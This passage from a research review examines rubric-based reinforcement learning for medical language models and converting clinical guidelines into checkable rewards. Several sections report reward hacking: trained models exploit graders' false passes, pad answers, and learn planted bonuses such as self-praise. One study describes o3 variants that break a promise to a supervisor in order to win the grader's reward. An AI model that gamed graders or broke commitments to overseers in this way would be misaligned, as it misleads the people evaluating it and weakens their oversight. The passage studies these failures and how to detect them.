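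Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, were much more selective. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each independently proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removed errors and grouped criteria with the same meaning. The researchers kept a criterion only if all three models had proposed it. Each rubric contained at most ten of these, plus two general criteria on factual correctness and appropriateness. They built rubrics this way for 5,166 questions, 70% of them from the medical set of Gunjal and colleagues and the rest from RubricHub.

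Two medical experts then rated the criteria for 17 questions, 136 from the full process and 136 from a single model, without knowing which method had produced them. Each expert judged 99.3% of the first group clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the second. Nearly all the criteria in both groups were medically valid. The single model's weakness was therefore writing valid criteria that had little bearing on the question, which is the problem the per-case view predicts for general standards. The study was small, and the experts rated only the criteria, without seeing the answers of the models trained on them.

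Training with the consensus rubrics gave mixed results. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score rose from 6.3 to 32.7 with the consensus rubrics, and to between 23.6 and 26.0 with rubrics from a single model. The advantage was much smaller across six medical tests, where the model averaged 49.3 with the consensus rubrics and 47.5 to 48.9 with single-model rubrics. Its IFEval score also fell from 87.3 to 45.3 with the consensus rubrics, but stayed above 80 with single-model rubrics. Later changes to the scoring recovered most of that loss. Each figure comes from one training run.

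Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring unanimity has drawbacks. It removes good criteria that only one model generated, and it does not protect against mistakes that all three models share.

### From a general standard to a case

The survey by Shan and Shao offers a way to reconcile the first two views. They borrow notation from Bayesian statistics, which describes how beliefs should change with new information. P(R) is how suitable each possible rubric R seems before anyone has seen the question. Learning the field narrows the choice, giving P(R | field), and reading the question x narrows it again, giving P(R | x). A general standard belongs at the first stage and a per-case rubric at the last.

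In the chest-pain example, a general standard would require accurate and safe advice. A medical standard would add criteria about emergency care and warning signs. If this user has already called an ambulance, criteria about what to do until it arrives would replace the one about getting emergency care.

On this view, using a general rubric for every question ignores information in the question. But most systems that write a rubric for each case write only one and treat it as the only possibility, when several would have been reasonable. Shan and Shao suggest, as a direction to explore, rewarding answers that do well across several plausible rubrics, which might make the quirks of any one harder to exploit. They also note that most of the methods they survey don't calculate any probabilities, and that writing a rubric for every question adds cost and delay.

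If case criteria were simply a narrowed-down standard, each criterion should be traceable to that standard. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, describes a check of this kind on the 1,135 criteria of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. A language model sorted the criteria, with some manual checks. It classed 150 as non-clinical, covering matters such as formatting, and found a supporting guideline passage for 881 of the other 985, or 89%. For 67 the relevant guideline did not address the point, for 28 it contradicted the criterion, and for 9 it described a gap in the evidence or a lack of consensus.

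Guidelines evidently contain most of the medical content that such rubrics need. But the search was for passages that matched finished criteria. It is harder to start from a guideline of perhaps a hundred pages and pick out the ten points that matter for one patient.

Some researchers now link criteria to published evidence when they create them. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for including one point or weighting it above another, and uses a pipeline that generates criteria from guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every criterion that makes a medical claim to the exact passage supporting it and the version of the document. Both are benchmarks for testing models, so they don't show whether such criteria would make a better reward for training.

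### What a decisive test would look like

Neither Gunjal and colleagues nor Li and colleagues trained a model on criteria from a real written standard. A direct test would need a set of questions that each have both a relevant guideline and an expert's reference answer. A language model would write three rubrics for every question, one from the guideline alone, one from the reference answer alone and one from both. Researchers would then train a separate copy of the same model on each set of rubrics, using the same grader and scoring method and about the same number of criteria.

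Two more versions would make the results easier to interpret. In one, the rubric writer would see the question but neither source. If guideline rubrics did no better than these, the guideline would have added nothing useful to what the writer already knew. In the other, the writer would turn the guideline into a fixed rubric without seeing any questions, which is the purest form of the first view. If rubrics from the guideline alone matched rubrics from both sources, developers would not need reference answers, which are expensive to collect.

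The differences may be small, so each version would need several training runs. Reference answers improved results with Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics by 3.9 points, and similar setups in their paper differed by 1.3. HealthBench would be a poor choice for the final comparison because it scores answers with per-case criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that in about a third of comparisons, a trained model scored higher on HealthBench's rubrics while graders without them preferred the original. A blind comparison by physicians without a rubric would be fairer. Questions where the guideline and the expert's answer differ would be the most revealing.

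## The view that a checklist is a stand-in that training will exploit

Whether a criterion comes from a medical society's guideline or from a physician who has read the case, training rewards the model only for passing it. The chest-pain rubric gives 3 points for naming warning signs because someone at home may need to recognise them, but the reward doesn't measure whether that person could. The model gets the 3 points for any reply that the grader decides has named warning signs, whatever its wording.

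Graders' mistakes can matter in training even though graders are right most of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that mistakes only add noise when a grader scores a fixed set of answers, but in reinforcement learning a systematic mistake becomes an incentive. A reply that wrongly passes a criterion is more likely to beat its group's average, so the model writes more replies like it and the grader repeats the mistake. A flaw that affects one reply in fifty at the start could affect most of them by the end. The averaging argument of Bhattarai and colleagues assumes that errors cancel out, but training makes systematic errors more common.

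A better source of criteria wouldn't remove this incentive. Much of the direct evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

### Separating grading errors from gaps in the rubric

Grading errors can raise a poor answer's score. So can a rubric that leaves out something important, such as whether the answer's claims are true. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to measure these two problems separately.

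They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions, using per-case rubrics from RubricHub. In each field they trained the model twice, once with GPT-4o mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses again with the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training, so any difference between its scores and the training reward comes from the grading. To look for gaps in the rubrics, they also had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, with and without the rubric.

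Before training, the team checked each grader's verdicts against the panel's majority.

| Grader | Field | Agreed with panel (%) | Wrongly passed (%) | Wrongly failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |

All seven graders they considered wrongly passed criteria more often than they wrongly failed them. The worst, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly passed 37.1% of the medical criteria. GPT-4o mini is a realistic choice of weak grader because Gunjal and colleagues also used it.

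To follow the errors during training, the team compared the model's responses at intervals of 25 steps. A criterion counts as newly passed if the training grader passes it now but didn't 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject) ÷ (weight of all newly passed criteria)

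If the grader newly passes criteria worth 10 points, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. The measure excludes what the model could already do. It is also conservative, because a criterion counts as an error only if every panel member rejects it.

| Field | Rate with GPT-4o mini | Rate with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
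| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the new credit the weak grader gave late in training was false, and in science most of it was false from the first measurement. Larger models did no better. In medicine, the false share for versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Training with the weak grader still improved the medical model. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 350, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The problem was that the training reward kept rising after the real improvement had stopped. HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. With the weak grader, the model went from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200 and ended at 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports the loss as a quarter, but its figures give 19%.) With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and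 ended at 31.6%.

These findings depend on the panel being right. The team compared the models with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses, using a score that gives equal weight to passes and fails. Panel members scored between 79 and 81 and GPT-OSS-120B about 80, while GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. So the weak grader looks worse when compared with other models than with human experts. Inconsistency among the experts would shrink the difference between graders, but the stronger models may also share habits that the experts don't.

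### Three ways to pass a criterion without meeting it

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly passed criteria from the four training runs. GPT-5.4 described each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types.

One medical criterion shows how the types differ. It requires the response to state that plasma, the liquid part of the blood, increases more than red cells do during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The responses in the table are invented.

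| Type of error | Share of cases | A response that might wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red cells do." (It doesn't mention dilution.) |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Pregnancy dilutes the blood." (The grader fills in the reason.) |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | "Blood volume changes a great deal in pregnancy." |

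The graders' instructions were to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so the first type of error wasn't due to a missing instruction. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Anyone turning a professional standard into criteria should probably split compound requirements, which are common in clinical guidelines because a recommendation often combines a treatment with the patients who should get it and the exceptions. Splitting would do little to reduce the other two types, which make up almost two thirds of the errors.

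### Credit for content that isn't there

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) studied an extreme form of the same problem, which they call vacuous credit. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model replies that guidelines differ between regions, but neither asks the question nor gives a schedule. The grader still marks the criterion as met.

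To find out how much the required content mattered to graders, researchers had GPT-5.5 edit each of 1,000 passing responses in two ways. One edit removed everything that met the criterion and kept the general remarks, and the other did the reverse.

| Grader | Still passed without the required content | Still passed without general remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

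Removing the content the criterion asked for lowered GPT-4o mini's pass rate by only 11 points more than removing padding did. This result depends on GPT-5.5 having made clean cuts, since a few leftover hints would make the graders look worse than they are, but retention rates of 70% and 82% are hard to explain that way.

A single mistaken award can affect other responses in the group. In the chest-pain example, suppose response 4, which met none of the criteria, contains the phrase "keep an eye on anything worrying" and the grader accepts this as naming warning signs. Its reward rises from 0 to 3/12. The advantage of response 3, which gives only the essential advice, then falls from zero to −0.39, so training discourages response 3 even though it is correct.

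Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.4 mini as the grader. The training reward rose while scores from a panel of stronger models fell, even though physicians had written the criteria.

One proposed remedy has the grader give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. A separate small model also tries to answer factual questions from the response alone, to test whether the response contains the facts. Between stages of training, the system rewords unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained keeps failing.

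The full *MetaRubric* method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test on medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO. The advantage was much smaller against other training algorithms. On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hard questions, Qwen3-4B scored 10.6 with GRPO, 13.0 with *MetaRubric* and 13.3 with Dr. GRPO, a modified GRPO. The checks for missing or unsupported content accounted for only about 1.2 of *MetaRubric*'s points. Each figure comes from one training run.

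In a follow-up experiment, Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model from the start on the final, revised rubric. It scored 9.0, below the 10.6 that GRPO reached with the original rubric. The revisions seem to have helped because they targeted the mistakes the model was making at the time. A medical society that updates its guideline every few years is too slow to do this, though a developer could revise the criteria drawn from the guideline.

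### Planting a flaw on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows an answer's true quality or all of the grader's biases, so it is hard to prove that a particular bias caused a particular failure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias themselves. One grader scored each response against the rubric, and a second checked for an irrelevant feature that added 0.5 to the reward. The four features they used were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the model began to increase its bonus at the expense of the task.

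They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on two sets of tasks, one about health and the other about following instructions. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task set. Training on HealthBench without any bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The model took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting a bonus. Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. The model tended to start exploiting a feature early if it was about as common in good responses as in poor ones. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The pattern is only suggestive, since there were six cases, but it is worrying for professional work because features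 that often accompany good answers, such as citing a guideline or recommending a specialist, may be the easiest to exploit.

Two of the combinations showed no exploitation. Wang and colleagues suspect that blessings were too rare in answers to ordinary instructions, and the chosen format too rare in health answers, for the model to discover the bonus in time. Reward hacking requires both a flaw in the grader and a model that happens to produce answers the flaw rewards.

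The team also built an AI agent that reads training logs and estimates when exploitation began, without seeing the separate rewards. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases, perhaps because a change in style shows only when early and late responses are compared. The comparison used only runs in which exploitation had occurred, so it could not measure false alarms.

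### Higher scores for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also studied a problem that better grading would not solve. They had the panel of three models compare the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time when it did not.

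The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics contributed to this by specifying what to include much more thoroughly than what to avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding faults or being correct throughout. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from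 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, although the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

Hiding the rubric from the model probably made this worse. When the researchers put the criteria in the original model's prompt, the panel scored its medical answers at 0.75, about twice the highest score that training without the criteria in the prompt achieved. The original model could therefore already meet most of the criteria when they were in its prompt. When they aren't, mentioning everything that might be on the list is a sensible way to score well.

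The loss of quality is hard to interpret from the scores alone. The panel worked without the per-case rubric, but its detailed instructions defined each quality and required a long answer with several errors to score below a short, accurate one. In effect, the panel used a general rubric that penalised padding, so the experiment shows that a per-case rubric and a general one gave conflicting results. No physician compared the answers to determine which rubric's result was right.

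The scale for factual correctness also counted false claims without adjusting for answer length. Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. The trained model may have made more claims at much the same error rate. That is still bad for a patient, who has to pick out more false statements from a longer answer.

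The pattern was milder in the model's answers to HealthBench conversations, where overall quality fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller drop to HealthBench's larger share of criteria about faults, which make up 22.5% of the weight. But those criteria can't explain it, because they weren't used in training and the panel didn't see them when it rated the answers. The difference in questions is a more likely cause.

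The obvious response is to add penalties, which the team lists as a next step. This may be harder than it sounds, since the model-written pitfalls that Gunjal and colleagues used helped little. Written standards could help because many list what to avoid, such as certain drugs in kidney disease, but they can include only the faults their writers thought of.

### Siding with the grader

A model that keeps earning reward from a grader's mistakes might learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's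 leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed the two. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and breaking the promise would let it finish a coding task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in which it rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate test of coding style, a copy of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the researchers didn't study rubrics, so it isn't yet known whether training on a professional checklist has the same effect.

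### Stronger graders, code checks and early stopping

The simplest response to these problems is to use a stronger grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, this cut the number of wrongly passed criteria to about a seventh. It also reduced the loss of overall quality, as GPT-5.4 rated it, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a stronger grader costs more to run. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a cheaper method, in which GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each request and a weaker model did the grading. The paper reports that the rubrics made the weaker model a more accurate grader, but the models trained with it still exploited its errors. Even a stronger grader can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

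Another reply is to let ordinary code decide whatever it can. Yu and colleagues at Huawei built such a system for questions about images. A language model finds the relevant value in the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. For the sodium bicarbonate question, the model would find "150 mEq" and the program would check the number. The model doesn't see the correct value, which it might copy, or the image, from which it might work out an answer that the response never gave. Code could handle about 61% of the criteria in the grader's training data, and a language model judged the rest.

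They tested the system on 1,000 deliberately bad responses and counted how often it gave credit that a response didn't deserve.

| Kind of response | With code checks (%) | Without code checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| Off topic | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0 | 21.2 |

Code checks reduced every kind of error, but not by much. The comparison is exact, so the remaining errors on those criteria come from finding the value to compare. This can go wrong when a response buries its answer in impressive jargon, or discusses the right answer and then chooses another. On responses written to fool the grader, criteria checked by code had a higher error rate (21.4%) than criteria judged by a model (13.7%), though the two groups contained different criteria.

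Models trained with the whole system averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 image tests, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models rewarded only for the final answer. Yu and colleagues didn't train a model with the same rubrics and no code checks, so the gain could come from the extra criteria rather than the code checks. For professional standards, the approach suits doses, dates, thresholds and citations, but it is much less useful for judging whether an explanation makes sense.

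A developer could also stop training when the real improvement stops. The training reward doesn't reveal this point, since it keeps rising, and regular grading by a panel of leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the trained model's own probabilities. The model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are, token by token, when the prompt includes the rubric and when it doesn't:

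gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the model's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it, which is the aim of training. In all four runs the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the score's peak.

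The benefit was small in these experiments. On medical questions with the weak grader, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% on the panel's score, while stopping at the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The method also treats answers written with the rubric as the ideal, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With the strong grader, the gap kept improving until near the end of training, so it gave no signal to stop early, even though the panel preferred the original medical model when it judged without the rubric.

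Other proposals change the rubric or how training uses it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective criteria before training starts, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria so that meeting easy ones can't make up for missing a critical one.

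## Clinical guidelines as a source of checkable criteria

Many clinical recommendations have the form "if the patient meets these conditions, do this". A programmer can turn such a rule into code that checks an answer. If most of a guideline worked this way, medicine would have something close to the verifiable rewards of mathematics. Researchers have converted thousands of recommendations into programs, which gives a first idea of how much of their content can be expressed as code.

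### Earlier computable guidelines

Languages for writing clinical decision rules that a computer can run have existed for decades. Arden Syntax was the subject of a 1994 paper, and PROforma was described in 2003. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* that these early systems worked on structured data, meaning values in fixed fields, such as an age or a blood result.

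That requirement probably limited where they could be used, because much of a patient's history is prose. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) collected the notes of 121 lung cancer patients, averaging 54,755 characters per patient. Someone had to write the rules, and someone had to read each patient's notes and fill in the fields before the rules could run. Language models can now attempt both jobs.

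### From recommendation to program

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) used programs of this kind to train a model. They started with 37,970 guideline documents and kept 841. They dropped incomplete documents and older duplicates, and kept only US sources because advice differs between countries. A language model then picked out candidate recommendations and recorded the patient group, condition, action and any exceptions for each.

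The team discarded candidates that named no concrete action or didn't fit the form of a condition followed by an action. It turned the others into decision trees, in which a series of yes-or-no questions leads to an outcome, and translated them into Python code.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidate recommendations | 4,750 |
| After discarding those that weren't condition-action rules | 3,923 |
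| After removing near-duplicates | 3,796 |
| Valid decision trees | 2,800 |
| Working programs | 2,793 |

The first filter removed 827 candidates, or 17%. Later, 996 of the 3,796 remaining recommendations failed as decision trees. A tree could fail because it was incomplete, a condition was unclear, a branch led nowhere or a variable had no support in the guideline. Excluding duplicates, about 60% of the candidates became programs.

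That 60% figure probably overstates how much of a guideline can become code. The extraction step took at most two recommendations from each section and used at most four sections per document. Documents averaged 3.7 sections, so many must have reached the limit. The figure also excludes any guideline text that didn't look like a recommendation. A language model judged whether each tree was valid, so some of the surviving programs may misstate their source.

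Guideline recommendations can be important even if they can't be converted into checks that a program can run. For example, "Discuss the risks and benefits with the patient" specifies no condition, and no program could judge whether the discussion was good, but a grader with a rubric could at least try.

### Making up patients to fit the rules

Suppose a guideline recommends drug A for adults with high blood pressure, but referral to a specialist if their eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30. This invented rule would become:

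```
def recommend(age, high_blood_pressure, egfr):
    if age < 18 or not high_blood_pressure:
        return "no recommendation"
    if egfr < 30:
        return "refer to specialist"
    return "drug A"
```

The software chooses values for the three inputs and runs the program. With the values 50, yes and 25, for example, the program returns "refer to specialist", so a question about a patient with those values has a known answer. Shen and colleagues generated 4,963 questions this way. They made sure the patients covered every branch of each tree and that cases needing no action didn't dominate. A language model wrote an explanation for each answer by putting the program's steps into words.

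They also made 5,028 "what if" questions. In the example, the question might state that a 50-year-old with an eGFR of 45 should receive drug A, without mentioning blood pressure. The model has to work out that the patient has high blood pressure, then give the recommendation if the eGFR were 25.

The model first learned to imitate the explanations for both kinds of question. The team then applied GRPO to the ordinary questions, with a simple reward:

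- −1 if the response is in the wrong format
- 0 if the format is right but the answer is wrong
- 1 if the answer matches the program's output

This reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. A response that refers the patient because of age gets the same reward of 1 as a response that cites the eGFR. The guideline supplies an answer key, so the method is closer to training on maths problems with known answers than to training on a rubric.

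The method also avoids the problem of matching a standard to a case. In a clinic, someone has to decide which rule applies, and not every value the rule needs is known. Here the software invents each patient to fit one rule, so the rule and all its values are known from the start.

### Did the programs help?

Shen and colleagues tested the trained model on four sets of medical questions from other sources. MedQA contains exam questions. The other three ask for a diagnosis based on published case reports (MedCaseReasoning), hospital records of abdominal pain (MIMIC-CDM-FI) or emergency department notes (ER-Reason). Every version in the table uses Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

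| Use of guidelines | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| Relevant passages in the prompt | 54.1 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 54.1 |
| Training on the guideline text | 48.5 |
| MedGuideX, with a grader also scoring the reasoning | 56.2 |
| MedGuideX | 58.8 |

Training on the text of the guidelines did more harm than good, perhaps because learning to continue a document is poor preparation for answering questions about a patient. Putting passages in the prompt helped very little. The guidelines were much more useful as a source of questions with known answers.

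The version with an added grader is the most relevant to rubrics. It began from the same partly trained model and kept the check on the final answer, but added a grader that judged whether the reasoning was consistent with the most relevant recommendation. This version scored 2.6 points lower than MedGuideX. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the precision of executable rules, but the reward for the final MedGuideX model doesn't use the programs to check reasoning either. The main difference seems to be the extra grader, whose mistakes may have outweighed the benefit of its feedback. Chance could also explain a gap of this size.

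The average gain of 5.5 points probably overstates how much the method would help elsewhere, because the team chose its training setup and final checkpoint by performance on two of the four tests. Accuracy rose by 8.7 and 6.9 points on those two, MedCaseReasoning and MedQA. The gains on the other two, 3.6 and 3.0 points, are probably a better guide. None of the four tests directly measures whether a model follows guidelines, and three ask only for a diagnosis, although much of the advice in guidelines is about what to do after the diagnosis.

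Two practising physicians also compared MedGuideX's explanations with those of GPT-5.0, without knowing which was which. They preferred MedGuideX in 93 judgements and GPT-5.0 in 28, and saw no difference in 39. The margin was widest for completeness (36 to 3) and almost disappeared for clarity (17 to 16). The comparison used only cases that both models had diagnosed correctly (30 in total), so it doesn't show how either model reasons when it is wrong. GPT-5.0 was still more accurate on the four tests, averaging 65.3%.

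### Two difficulties with rewarding the path

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so a developer might also want to reward it for following the guideline's path. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) describes two difficulties with this.

Several valid paths can support the same decision, which has been called path multiplicity. For example, a British guideline and a Brazilian one work through different considerations but reach the same recommendation on when to use a sensitive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. If the reward compares a model's reasoning with only one guideline, a model that follows the other loses credit for sound reasoning.

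A model can also follow a guideline correctly and still give the wrong answer, because a valid path may not answer the patient's question. The paper calls this the path–answer gap. The path might end with a diagnostic test or a decision about eligibility when the question was which treatment to give. In the troponin example, the full answer goes beyond the last step of either guideline.

Their training method, GUIDER, has the model play two roles. In one, it answers the question and states its path. In the other, under a different prompt, it proposes four paths that a guideline might support, having learned from paths that come with the training cases. The reward for an answer is:

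reward = C × (1 + 0.2 × P)

C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. P is the credit for the path. Multiplying by C means that a wrong answer earns nothing, however good its path, which deals with the path–answer gap. P comes from comparing the stated path with each of the four proposals:

P = sum over the proposals of (w × s × J)

Here s measures how much of the training case's annotated path the proposal covers, and w is a weight that rises steeply with s. J is the number of distinct words the stated path and the proposal share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

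A simplified example with two proposals shows how far this solves path multiplicity. Proposal A covers the whole annotated path (s = 1). Proposal B is a valid alternative that covers half of that path (s = 0.5), and the two proposals share 30% of their words. With GUIDER's settings and s left unscaled, A gets a weight of about 0.92 and B about 0.08.

| The answer's path | P | Reward if the answer is correct |
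|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| Same as B | 0.32 | 1.06 |

The valid alternative earns only a third as much path credit, because the weights still depend on one annotated path. If all four responses in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in P, and GRPO turns even small differences into large advantages when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Training would then discourage path B whenever the group's other responses mostly followed A.

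Scoring paths by shared words can also miss steps that mean the same thing in different words, as Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge. A more serious problem may be that it can treat contradictory steps as identical. Before comparing two paths, the software drops common words and anything of one or two characters, so "metastases" matches "no metastases", "eGFR < 30" matches "eGFR ≥ 30", and the tumour stages T1 and T4 disappear. A wrong final answer still earns nothing, but a correct answer can receive full credit for a path that contradicts the patient's record.

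### GUIDER's results

The main test used multiple-choice questions on cancer care from *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to MedGuideX. The accuracy score gives more weight to questions with more options. The adherence score is a grader's rating of how well the reasoning follows the guideline. All versions use Qwen3-14B.

| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
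| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitating answers, then a reward for answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitating answers and paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitating answers and paths, then a reward for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Teaching the model to imitate paths as well as answers raised adherence by 18 points but cut accuracy by 14. This is good evidence that following a guideline and answering correctly are separate skills, at least on these questions. GUIDER was the only method to do well on both measures.

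It isn't clear how much of GUIDER's advantage comes from its reward. Its training began with the model that had imitated answers, which already scored 78.0, while the version with a simpler reward for answers and paths began with the model that scored 64.0. A fairer comparison would start both from the same model.

The benefit was also less consistent on other benchmarks. On RealMedQA, a set of realistic clinical questions with scores out of 5, GUIDER scored 1.90, compared with 1.81 for the version that rewarded only answers. The difference was larger on the lung cancer cases from *CancerGUIDE*, at 2.40 against 1.75. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special training for these tests, scored higher than GUIDER on both, with 2.8 and 2.6, although it had trailed GUIDER by 12.5 points on MedGUIDE. Some of GUIDER's lead on MedGUIDE therefore probably came from training on the same kind of question.

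### Invented patients and real records

MedGUIDE is convenient for testing whether models follow guidelines because its source material is already written as flowcharts. These contain treatment advice from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. Li and colleagues selected 55 charts covering 17 cancers, leaving out any that contained loops or had ambiguous endings.

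These exclusions make scoring easier but may remove some of the harder parts of medicine. A loop can mean a return to an earlier step, such as another scan after treatment. An ambiguous ending may mark a decision left to the doctor and patient. Anyone who turns guidelines into checks will face the same temptation to keep the parts that are easy to score.

For each path through a chart, a language model wrote a description of a patient who would follow it. The answer options were the endings of the same chart. This produced 16,000 questions, and filtering by automated quality ratings left 7,747. Six people supplied the clinical ratings used to train one of the automated raters. They were a third-year medical student and five people from biology, bioengineering and population health programmes, though the paper calls them medical experts.

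Some questions also reveal the answer in their wording, so a model could get them right without knowing the guideline. In one printed example, the plan is to start six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy, and the question is what the appropriate next step in consolidation therapy is. The correct option is arsenic trioxide consolidation. In another, the question is whether doctors should consider irradiating the whole lung, and the correct option is to consider it.

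Even so, GPT-4.1, the best of the 25 models that Li and colleagues tested, answered only 64.4% of the questions correctly. With the relevant chart in the prompt, the highest score was 78%. These were 2025 models and current ones would presumably do better, but the result shows that a model can have the rules in its prompt and still fail to follow them.

*CancerGUIDE* is a much more realistic test. Thirteen oncologists traced 121 real lung cancer patients through the NCCN chart, recording each step and the final treatment. Tracing one patient took 46.5 minutes on average, which cost almost $400 at $500 per hour. The patients followed 82 different paths to 48 treatments.

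The best models chose the same treatment as the oncologist for 36.4% of patients. GPT-4.1 did so for 29.8%, less than half its score on MedGUIDE. The scores are not directly comparable, because MedGUIDE offers a short list of options, but long real records are evidently much harder for models than short invented ones.

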